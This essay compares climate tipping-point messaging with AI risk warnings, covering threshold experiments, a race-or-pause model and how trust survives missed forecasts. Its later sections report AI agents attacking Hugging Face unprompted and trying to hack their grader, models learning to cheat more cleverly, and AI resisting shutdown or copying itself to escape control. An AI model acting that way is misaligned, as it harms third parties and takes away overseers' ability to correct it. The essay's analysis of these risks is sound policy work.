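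In two other conditions, a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range. When the range narrowed to between $84 and $156, the chance of avoiding catastrophe hardly changed (38%). When it narrowed to between $108 and $132, the chance rose to 61%, but with only ten groups per condition this could easily be luck (p = 0.16). Groups paid significantly more after the warning with the narrower range, but only two of the ten paid the $132 that guaranteed safety, though it would have cost each member just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

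Some earlier experiments found that uncertainty about the threshold can increase cooperation. According to Dannenberg and colleagues' review, Michael McBride found that uncertainty reduced cooperation when the shared benefit was small but could increase it when the benefit was large. Ramzi Suleiman and colleagues found that uncertainty helped when the average target was high, and Koji Kotani and colleagues found that a moderate amount could help.

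A plausible reason for this is that uncertainty strengthens the motive to contribute for people who would otherwise be sure that their contribution is useless, and weakens it for people who would otherwise be sure that theirs is decisive. For example, if a group needs exactly 180 units and is heading for 150, one person's extra unit achieves nothing. If the target might be anywhere from 120 to 240, that extra unit could be the one that reaches it.

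### Two states choosing between a race and a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses a model to apply similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. It argues that a state will prefer to pause if it thinks losing control would be harmful enough. This is a reply to critics of a moratorium, who argue that each state would do better to keep racing whatever its rival does. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

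In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. One of them always wins, and racing improves a state's odds. If the winner paused, its AI is safe, and if it raced, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control. If control is kept, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If control is lost, both states get −C, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

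If its rival pauses, a state also does best to pause when:

C ≥ W × q × k/p − 1

Here q is the chance that the rival wins if both pause, p is the risk from racing (15%), and k is how much racing improves the odds, from 0 (no help) to almost 1 (a nearly guaranteed win). σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When σ is high, small differences in ability and speed predict the winner less reliably, so k is lower. At σ = 0.1, k is 0.78.

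For two equally capable states (q = 0.5), the paper's formulas give these results.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pausing and both racing are stable if C is | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the middle range, the states face the same coordination problem as players who know their target. Both would rather pause together, but each needs to trust the other to do so. For two states with the values in the first row, a warning that raises C from 1 to 3 could make a race no longer inevitable, but they would still race if neither trusted the other to stop.

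The first and third rows suggest a problem with warnings about fast take-off. A warning that the first state to build a self-improving system will leave everyone else behind raises the perceived winner's advantage as well as the fear of losing control. Raising W from 0.7 to 1 doubles the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 0.8 to 1.6. The warning could therefore increase concern in both governments and make a pause less likely.

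Inequality between the states can also prevent a joint pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both paused, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If C is 2, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the trailing state prefers to race because racing gives it a chance to catch up. The trailing state would join a pause only if C were above about 3.7.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. They acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. Polls also can't measure how heavily a government weighs the danger against the potential gains.

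### When nobody knows where control would be lost

The model includes uncertainty about who will win but not about where the danger begins, so its finding that uncertainty favours a pause doesn't contradict the laboratory results. Racing is less attractive when people are unsure who will win, but not knowing where the danger begins makes each further step seem less risky, which makes restraint less attractive.

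A small change to the model can represent an unknown limit. Suppose people lose control of AI once its ability passes a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between today's level, a, and a higher level, b. If racing raises AI's ability by r units, the risk of losing control is p = r/(b − a). The table uses two equal states with W = 1, r = 15 and a fixed advantage from racing of k = 0.78.

| Width of the range | Risk from racing | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable |
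|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 15% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 5% | 6.8 |
| 1,500 | 1% | 38 |

In principle, the result still holds when the limit is unknown, because a large enough loss from crossing it still favours a pause. But the loss has to rise roughly in proportion to the width of the range of possible limits. No one has measured such a limit for AI, so two governments could look at the same systems and place themselves in different rows of the table.

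In the model, uncertainty weakens the case for a pause only if it leads a government to think the limit is further away. A government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25% behaves exactly like one that is certain it is 15%.

The choice between racing and pausing also leaves out the smaller decisions that governments usually face. A government may only have to decide whether to allow one more training run, which moves AI one unit into a 100-unit range of possible thresholds and adds one percentage point of risk. If that run brings a large share of the commercial or military gain, allowing it looks sensible, and the same reasoning will apply to the next run. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since the states in their model move only once and have no middle option, such as continuing with more safety work.

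Under these models, cooperation should be easier on AI than on the climate in one respect, because few actors can build the most capable systems. A player in a group of ten bears a tenth of the total loss, whereas one of two equal states bears half of it. Each state's own interest is therefore much closer to the common interest, although citizens of every other country would share the loss without having a say.

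States can also add a penalty of their own that doesn't depend on where the limit lies. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. If a state loses more from such restrictions than it gains by staying out, it has a reason to join as long as it expects others to join too.

### What the games leave out

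Players in these experiments knew that a threshold existed, how much they would lose by crossing it, and exactly what each unit of protection did. Even the players who did not know the odds had no reason to suspect that someone had invented the danger. People who hear a warning about AI may doubt all of this, and the two sides of a public debate will give them different answers.

The stakes are also small. A student who loses €15 of the experimenters' money faces nothing like a permanent loss of control, and may take chances that a government would not. But the payments are real, which makes them better evidence of costly behaviour than survey pledges. The experiments also changed the players' actual payoffs rather than the wording of a message, so they show how people respond to different kinds of limit once they fully accept them.

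Most citizens can't reduce the risk from AI in small increments themselves, because companies and governments decide on training runs and moratoriums. Voters can put pressure on politicians, for example by punishing a government that races to develop AI or rewarding one that signs an agreement. The Magdeburg experiment didn't test this kind of pressure, because each student represented a whole country with no voters, parties or elections.

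## Deadlines, policy limits and missed dates

Groups in the Magdeburg games cooperated far better when they knew the exact limit. This gives a person who warns of a real danger a reason to name an exact limit, and a date is one that everyone understands. But a date can be far more exact than the science behind it, and it eventually passes.

### How a temperature limit became "twelve years"

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how climate policy acquired a deadline. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. From the mid-1990s they increasingly treated 2 °C of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5 °C. By then, scientists had found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so they could turn a temperature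 limit into a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out, and two research institutions put clocks on their websites to count down that time.

Another method estimates when warming will reach the limit at its present rate, without using the budget. On that basis, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded in October 2018 that the world would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. They used only the earliest year in the range, treated a projection of what would happen if warming continued at the same rate as a deadline for changing course, and equated reaching 1.5 °C with catastrophe.

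A countdown based on a carbon budget can mislead. In a hypothetical case where people can still emit 400 units and currently emit 40 a year, the clock shows ten years. But if emissions start falling now in a straight line, they can take 20 years to reach zero without exceeding the budget, because they will average 20 units a year.

| Years of waiting before emissions fall | Budget left | Years available to reach zero |
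|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each year of waiting removes two years from the time available. Waiting five years would double the pace required, but someone who sees "ten years" may think there is time to wait. A measure that takes 15 years could still be part of a successful plan, but someone else may think it comes too late.

Asayama and colleagues accept that the deadline may have created urgency. They credit the headlines with sparking calls for radical action, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. But the fact that protests followed the headlines is weak evidence that the headlines caused them, and Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike two months before the IPCC published its report.

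Asayama and colleagues worry more about what governments do under a deadline, since a government can also move it. One way is to let the temperature pass the limit for a while and count only the final temperature. Another is solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature down while emissions continue. They compare this to borrowing time, a debt that people could repay only by removing carbon from the air on a large scale. They also fear that governments could use an emergency to justify authoritarian measures, and that a policy that meets the deadline will count as a success even if it is unjust. They did not test these political arguments in an experiment.

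Some climate deadlines have already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 essay in which seven prominent figures gave the world three years to safeguard the climate. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. Anyone who took this literally had little reason to keep working for those goals after 2020. Mike Hulme, who wrote the 2019 paper with Asayama, wants campaigners to stop chasing one deadline after another. He told the environmental magazine Grist that the 1.5 °C goal had always been practically impossible.

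### The critique by Kopp and colleagues

Kopp and colleagues object to the idea of a tipping point itself, both as a description of the science and as a way of moving people to act. They first object to its breadth, since researchers have applied it to ocean currents and rainforests, but also to migration, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. These have little in common. The word "point" also suggests a precision that most of the research lacks.

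Social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades. People can also disagree about whether a tipping point is good or bad. In December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point "with irreversible consequences". Many negotiators at that month's climate conference hoped it would.

Kopp and colleagues also doubt that tipping points prompt action. According to research they cite, people are most likely to act in advance when a threat seems fairly certain and close in place and time. Climate tipping points are uncertain and global, and people may not recognise one while it is happening. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. Democracies often change policy after a visible crisis, when people who already have a solution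 are finally heard. Kopp gave the example of New York, which put extensive resources into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

This is a problem for any danger that gives no visible warning, because by the time a crisis came, it would be too late to act. Kopp and colleagues offer the partial answer that an extreme coastal flood can persuade a city to plan for high seas, and the plan can include the extra rise that a collapsing ice sheet would bring. That works only where a smaller disaster of the same kind comes first.

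Their last objection concerns policy. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a policy limit mainly to reduce economic harm and protect vulnerable places. "Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points", a well-known 2022 review, found nothing physically special about that temperature. It concluded that the world may already have passed the tipping points of five systems, and that the risk of passing these and others keeps growing with warming. Governments might be justified in making an extreme effort to stop at 1.49 °C if scientists knew that several systems would tip at exactly 1.50 °C.

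People still confuse policy limits with tipping points. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that this confusion was common even among participants in the international climate negotiations, and both journalists and scientists have written of "the 1.5 °C tipping point".

A weight limit on a bridge is a similar kind of rule. Engineers choose it to keep the risk low, and they don't expect the bridge to fall when a lorry one kilogram over the limit drives across. If drivers thought the sign gave the breaking point, every overweight lorry that crossed safely would make the engineers look wrong. Kopp fears that climate scientists will look wrong in the same way if people notice that "nothing happened" when warming passed 1.5 °C. The comparison makes the climate limit seem safer than it is, since engineers leave a margin of safety, while some climate systems may tip below 1.5 °C.

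Kopp and colleagues recommend describing each system by its own traits, such as whether its change is abrupt or irreversible, and telling the public that every fraction of a degree matters. For outcomes whose likelihood nobody can estimate, they suggest the phrase "potential surprises". They fear effects such as fatalism and lost credibility, but present these as hypotheses for others to test. Experiments so far give those hypotheses little support, though none has followed an audience past a missed date.

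### The defence by Lenton and others

Timothy Lenton replied in an email to Grist that tipping points are real and well established, in societies as well as in the climate, and that the critique might lead readers to think they do not exist. He said it misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify what they meant. He also said that the idea helps people understand the risks, but he based this on his own experience. Most of his reply concerns whether tipping points exist, and Kopp and colleagues do not deny that they exist in some systems.

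Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton, answered the charge of vagueness more fully in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026). They reserve the term "tipping point" for systems with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence (the change is hard to reverse). If one of these is weak or absent, they call the change an important transition instead.

They describe feedback with a number called the loop gain, g:

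Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx is a change in the system, and g is how much further change each unit of that change causes in the next round. If g is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the change sustains itself. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and their total is finite. One of their own examples shows that feedback alone is not enough to make a change self-sustaining. They report that 1 °C of Arctic warming melts about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and that the darker water then adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If that ratio stays the same in every round, g is 0.3 to 0.5, and total warming levels off at between 1.4 and 2 °C.

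Abrams and colleagues also concede that "point" is a simplification. Whether the Amazon tips depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and how much forest people have cut down. Many combinations of the four can tip the forest, so the temperature at which it tips depends on the other three. They keep the word because the literature uses it and because "point" can also mean a moment in time. *Tipping into Confusion*, a short commentary on the dispute, likewise treats the term as shorthand for complex changes in feedback.

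The stricter definition addresses much of the objection about vagueness, and it is consistent with the view of Kopp and colleagues that researchers have overused the term. It doesn't give campaigners a date, because a limit that shifts with rainfall and logging can't be tied to a fixed temperature or year. It also doesn't show how the public understands the word.

*An Up-HILL Battle* (Macneill, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, describes focus groups with 29 of its staff. Participants relied heavily on the everyday meanings of scientific terms. Their emotional reactions depended less on the terms than on the context, including how soon and how likely they assumed the event was. The participants were all volunteers from the service, so the results may not apply to the public. If they do, replacing "tipping point"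 with "potential surprise" will matter less than giving the timescale and the odds.

Macneill and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that communicating about tipping points increases perceived climate risk. This is slightly overstated, because the Norwegian experiment they cite found a small rise in personal concern.

### What a failed forecast does to trust

*Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 forecasts had been wrong. Many gave no hint that the date was uncertain.

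This record is strong evidence against confident forecasts but only weak evidence against cautious ones. If each of 48 independent catastrophes had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 1 in 45,000. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 9%. Rode and Fischbeck add that people only observe apocalyptic forecasts when they fail. If the worst of them had come true, no one would be left to observe it.

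How much a failure should damage trust depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable warner's probabilities are correct. If the warner is unreliable, there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen, whatever the forecast. Then nothing happens. For a forecast with probability f, Bayes' rule gives:

trust afterwards = (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + 0.95)

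For a forecast of 70%, this is 0.30/1.25, or 24%. For a forecast of 20%, it is 0.80/1.75, or about 46%.

| Forecast | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 70% | 24% | 93% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who gives cautious warnings can see several of them not come true before losing as much trust as a confident forecaster loses after one miss. If they give five separate events a 20% chance each and none happens, the listener's trust is still about 30%.

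A confident warner loses more trust than a cautious one when a predicted date passes, but can still cause more alarm. Before the first date passes, the listener takes a forecast of 70% to mean a real chance of 37.5%, halfway between 70% and the 5% that applies if the warner is unreliable. If that forecast fails and the warner issues another forecast of 70%, the listener puts the chance at about 21%. A warner who says 20% both times gets 12.5% and then 12%. Confidence also attracts attention. Rode and Fischbeck found that catastrophic forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did, so the most visible forecasts may come from people with the least expertise.

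One proposed remedy is for forecasters to make smaller, shorter-term predictions regularly, so that the public can check their record before deciding whether to believe the large ones.

### False alarms about the weather

Weather warnings offer a better test of the cry-wolf effect than predictions of apocalypse do, because people receive many of them and soon learn whether they were right. In one of two such studies cited by Kopp and colleagues, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Participants followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

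Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that Americans were less likely to protect themselves from tornadoes in counties with more false warnings. An earlier statistical study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter suggests that false warnings can lead to more deaths. They estimated that expected deaths from a tornado rise by 12% to 29% when an area's false-alarm rate is one standard deviation higher.

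The two tornado studies compare places that may also differ in other ways. A false tornado warning was usually a reasonable forecast of a familiar kind of event, whereas a person may hear only a few forecasts of global catastrophe in a lifetime. In the experiment on icy roads, stating the odds helped people without requiring better forecasts, which is encouraging for anyone who has to warn about something uncertain.

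### Limits that pass unseen

The calculation of trust assumes that everyone can see whether the event happened, which isn't true of a point of no return. If a warner says that it will be too late after 2030, the world may look the same in January 2031 whether the claim was right or wrong. The listener is equally likely to see nothing either way, so their trust stays at 50%. The warner loses no trust if the claim is wrong, but anyone who believes it may stop trying. A mistaken claim can discourage people for years because no event refutes it.

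Claims that a limit has already been passed raise the same problem. The Global Tipping Points Report of October 2025 declared that warm-water coral reefs had reached their tipping point, according to Utrecht University's *UU researchers contribute to Global Tipping Points Report*. A diver can see that a reef is dying, but can't tell by looking whether it would recover if the ocean cooled.

A system that passes a limit can sometimes recover. In the standard model of a tipping point, a system just past its limit tips slowly and returns to its old state if the pressure drops early enough. Some slow parts of the climate may behave this way, so a short period above their limits need not tip them. Climate Matters' *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?*, a University of Hamburg blog post, says some researchers now seem to prefer the idea of overshoot because it is better defined, but that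 the term is unlikely to replace "tipping point". A message about overshoot still gives people something to do after the date has passed, which is to bring the temperature down quickly.

### Dates for AI

Forecasts about AI often name a year. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The group's median estimates were already somewhat later than that. They have since graded the scenario's predictions against events and revised their dates, first to later years and then back towards earlier ones. Someone who remembers only the title may take it as a prediction that either comes true in 2027 or fails.

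A forecaster can honestly keep moving a date back. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI systems will take over AI research, if they have not already done so. The median date is then always about three years away, so the forecaster has to move it back by a year after every year in which the takeover doesn't happen, even though the yearly chance hasn't changed. People should therefore expect repeated delays for a while even if the forecaster is right, but each delay is also evidence for a lower yearly chance. If a listener starts out thinking that 20% and 5% a year are equally likely to be correct, the probability that 20% is correct falls to 37% after three years without a takeover and 15% after ten.

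Some warnings give a date without a probability. In September 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the words "maybe a year". One listener may take "maybe" to mean 70% and another 20%. In the example above, if the year passes quietly, the first listener's trust falls to 24% and the second's to 46%, although they heard the same words. Stating a probability or naming an event that everyone could recognise would prevent this.

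Researchers could test how the public reacts to revised dates by giving participants different accounts of the same forecaster. Some would read that the forecaster changed the date early and explained why, others that the forecaster said nothing when the date passed, and others that the forecaster had given a range from the start. They could measure trust in the forecaster separately from concern about AI, since someone who stops believing a date may still fear the danger.

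### When a company sets the threshold

AI developers also set their own thresholds. A capability threshold is a decision rule that requires a company to take certain precautions before it continues if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, a company might decide that a model that can break into well-defended computer networks must not go on general sale until it has stronger safeguards.

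Such a threshold is a line people have chosen, like the 1.5 °C limit. A model that crosses it has shown a dangerous ability, but people can still restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. If the rule works, they do so when the model crosses the line. A headline such as "AI has crossed a critical threshold" could lead readers to think control is already lost, and when nothing dramatic follows, they may dismiss the next warning.

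The opposite mistake is to think that a model below the threshold is safe. The tests may miss an ability, or the company may have set the threshold too high, so people could lose control of a system that never crossed it. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient threshold, but this doesn't change where any point of no return lies.

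## How AI take-off and loss of control differ from climate tipping points

How far the climate experiments apply to AI depends on which claims people make about thresholds in AI and whether audiences see the dangers of AI and climate change differently.

### The claims in current AI warnings

Prominent AI warnings combine the four threshold claims (a limit, abrupt change, irreversibility and nearness) in different ways.

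Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Later that month, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) urged governments to prepare for AI that rapidly speeds up its own development. Its co-authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Paul Christiano also warned of losing control in a statement that September, quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave his reasons in three lectures in November, published with an introduction as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had given a blunter warning in the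 title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Warning | Is there a limit? | Is change abrupt? | Is it irreversible? | Is the limit near? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | "Critical levels of capability", not specified | AI is advancing "drastically faster" | Not among his two reasons for slowing down | A far more dangerous swarm of AI agents in 6–12 months |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research | Years of progress in "months or less" | AI might "irreversibly escape human control" | Some experts expect full automation within a few years |
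| Christiano, September and November | Not specified | Much faster gains within a year or two | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | Possibly as early as 2027 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (title only) | Building superhuman AI | Not stated | Yes, everyone dies | Not stated |

Only Chan and colleagues make all four claims, and they hedge them. According to the Spanish-language news report *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, from Diario TI, they call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and do not present an explosion as inevitable. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) that they think the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

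Two news stories about the paper refer to a point of no return in their headlines: *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) and *"The window for action may close"* (Stan, 2026). The wording implies that this point is still ahead, so there is still reason to act. Chan and colleagues also list measures governments could take, such as placing auditors inside companies and making it possible to shut down risky experiments. Health research suggests that including such measures matters, since frightening messages worked about twice as well when they explained that a remedy works.

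The book's title also implies that the remedy is for nobody to build the system. But "anyone" means that every developer would have to hold back, which is hard to achieve. If five developers each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance of all five doing so would be only 59%.

### Nine differences from the climate

The table lists the main differences and how each would probably affect a threshold message about AI, compared with a similar climate message. Most of these effects are inferences.

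| How AI differs | Probable effect on a threshold message | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure like temperature | Weaker | Tested in money games, inferred for AI |
| No past example of the final outcome | Weaker, though smaller incidents may compensate | Inferred |
| Deeper disagreement among experts | Weaker | Inferred |
| The hazard may resist correction | More concern, less belief that late action can work | Inferred |
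| Years, not decades | More urgency, less belief that laws will arrive in time | Inferred |
| Few direct decision-makers | Weaker for personal action, stronger for political pressure | Inferred |
| Large expected benefits | Weaker for stopping, less so for slowing down | Inferred |
| Familiar from fiction | Unclear | Surveys on a climate film, inferred for AI |
| Less prior knowledge | Stronger, but the change may not last | Inferred from climate studies |

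### Measures, precedents and experts

Scientists disagree about where many climate tipping points lie, but they measure warming on the same scale. AI has no such scale, though one candidate is the share of AI research that AI does itself. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

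It is hard to estimate from that figure when an explosion might start. The share doubled about once a month, but two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace can't last. If it instead rose by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in about 15 months. Neither projection shows whether an explosion would start at 50%, at 100% or not at all. In the Magdeburg games, groups cooperated far better when everyone knew the limit, but AI developers and governments have no such shared number. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research they have automated and how fast AI is progressing, which would at least give everyone the same data.

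There is also no past case of people permanently losing control to AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own experience. They contrast AI with nuclear war, suggesting that the 1983 film *The Day After* moved its audience partly because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

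Geological records show abrupt climate shifts in the past, while AI take-off has no such precedent. This difference may matter little to the public, since nobody remembers those shifts.

Smaller AI incidents may create some of the visible crises that can open the way for policy, and that Kopp and colleagues think climate tipping points rarely provide. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei writes that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. The attack is the kind of crisis that can lead to policy, but it could also reassure people. Amodei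 says it is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Experts disagree about AI take-off more deeply than climate scientists disagree about warming. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. The researchers answered before most of the evidence in the current warnings existed.

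People who hear experts contradict each other have a reason to wait. Some of those now giving warnings also work for the companies that build the systems. Listeners may trust them more because they are criticising their own industry, or less because they suspect a sales pitch. Amodei says that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

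### A hazard that may resist correction

Unlike a melting ice sheet, an AI system might act against the people trying to correct it. Amodei reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the program that was grading them. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that shutting down an AI system during a takeover is harder than it sounds.

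The take-off equation gives no reason to think the change would be permanent. It could be permanent, however, if AI systems copied themselves to other computers or hid what they were doing, because removing the original cause would then no longer restore control.

A reader who accepts that an AI could resist its makers has more to fear, but less reason to think that action could work after control is lost. The effect on willingness to act therefore depends on whether the message explains what people can do before then. Readers may also find this kind of resistance harder to believe than the physics of melting ice.

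### Who can act, and how quickly

Kopp and colleagues note that people are most likely to prepare for threats that seem close. A limit that AI might reach within a few years should therefore seem more urgent than one the climate might reach in decades.

But the short span also makes it harder to believe that governments can respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Because laws take time, he suggests in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that companies should agree on standards voluntarily while legislators work. This remedy is fast enough to be credible, but it gives ordinary citizens little to do.

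Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Asking people for personal sacrifice to reduce AI risk would therefore make little sense, but voters who want to apply pressure have a clearer target.

The small number of decision-makers also means that a warning can work without influencing the public. Alberto reports that soon after Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for his proposal. A survey experiment would miss any effect on these three executives because it measures the average change among thousands of people.

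### Benefits, fiction and room to change minds

Many people look forward to rapid progress in AI, while few would look forward to the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. A prediction that AI progress will suddenly accelerate can therefore sound like good news. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring such benefits much sooner.

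In the formula for the value of acting, the benefits of AI count against delay. A one-year delay postpones them by a year, while a permanent ban gives them up entirely, so they should weaken support for stopping AI more than support for slowing it down. Explaining why the extra time would make AI safer answers the objection about lost benefits better than only describing the danger.

Fiction has made loss of control easy to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*, and worry that such stories make an AI takeover seem to belong with superheroes and villains. Journalists sometimes refer to science fiction too. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes a threshold "once confined to science fiction". Some readers may take this as proof that the fiction has come true, and others as a reason for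 doubt. The closest evidence is the surveys on *The Day After Tomorrow*, but they covered one film about one danger, so they do not show how decades of stories about robots affect people's response to a warning.

The last difference is prior knowledge. Most Germans in the experiment on threshold wording were already worried about the climate, and people who have thought less about AI may have more room to change their minds. In a June 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues helped run, about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

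Threshold wording may affect opinion about AI less than this suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that a steady share of people in various polls, about 60%, said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In Norway, threshold wording mainly increased concern among people who were already concerned. Opinions that change easily after reading one article may also change back after reading another.

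### Exponential growth bias

People usually underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it by asking people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 by intuition. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000, but a straight line through the last two numbers reaches only 613. It was common for two thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

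Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele, who found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it.

The next table shows a quantity that doubles every four months, next to a straight line drawn through its first doubling.

| Months | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
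| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

After eight months the two are still close. After two years, the doubling quantity has grown 64-fold and the line only 7-fold.

The gap matters even more for predicting when a threshold will be reached. Suppose the threshold is 32. The doubling quantity reaches it after 20 months, but someone who follows the straight line expects it after 124 months, more than ten years. Updating the forecast later only partly corrects the mistake. At month 12, the quantity has risen by 4 in the past four months, so a new straight line puts the threshold two years away, when it is only eight months away.

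Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. That is plausible, but the experiments they cite did not test reactions to AI scenarios. The bias might even give threshold messages an advantage over gradual ones, because readers of "AI could pass this limit within two years" don't have to do the calculation that "AI ability doubles every four months" requires. They do, however, have to trust whoever did it.

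Research from the pandemic suggests how to reduce the bias. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they were told how long cases took to double than when they were told the growth rate. Participants also judged the benefit of protective measures better when it was expressed as time gained than as cases avoided. Also in 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that instructing Americans to avoid the bias increased their support for social distancing.

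Amodei already presents slowing down as a way to gain time, saying that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. We don't know whether this framing works as well for AI as it did during the pandemic, when people could compare the curve with new case numbers every day.

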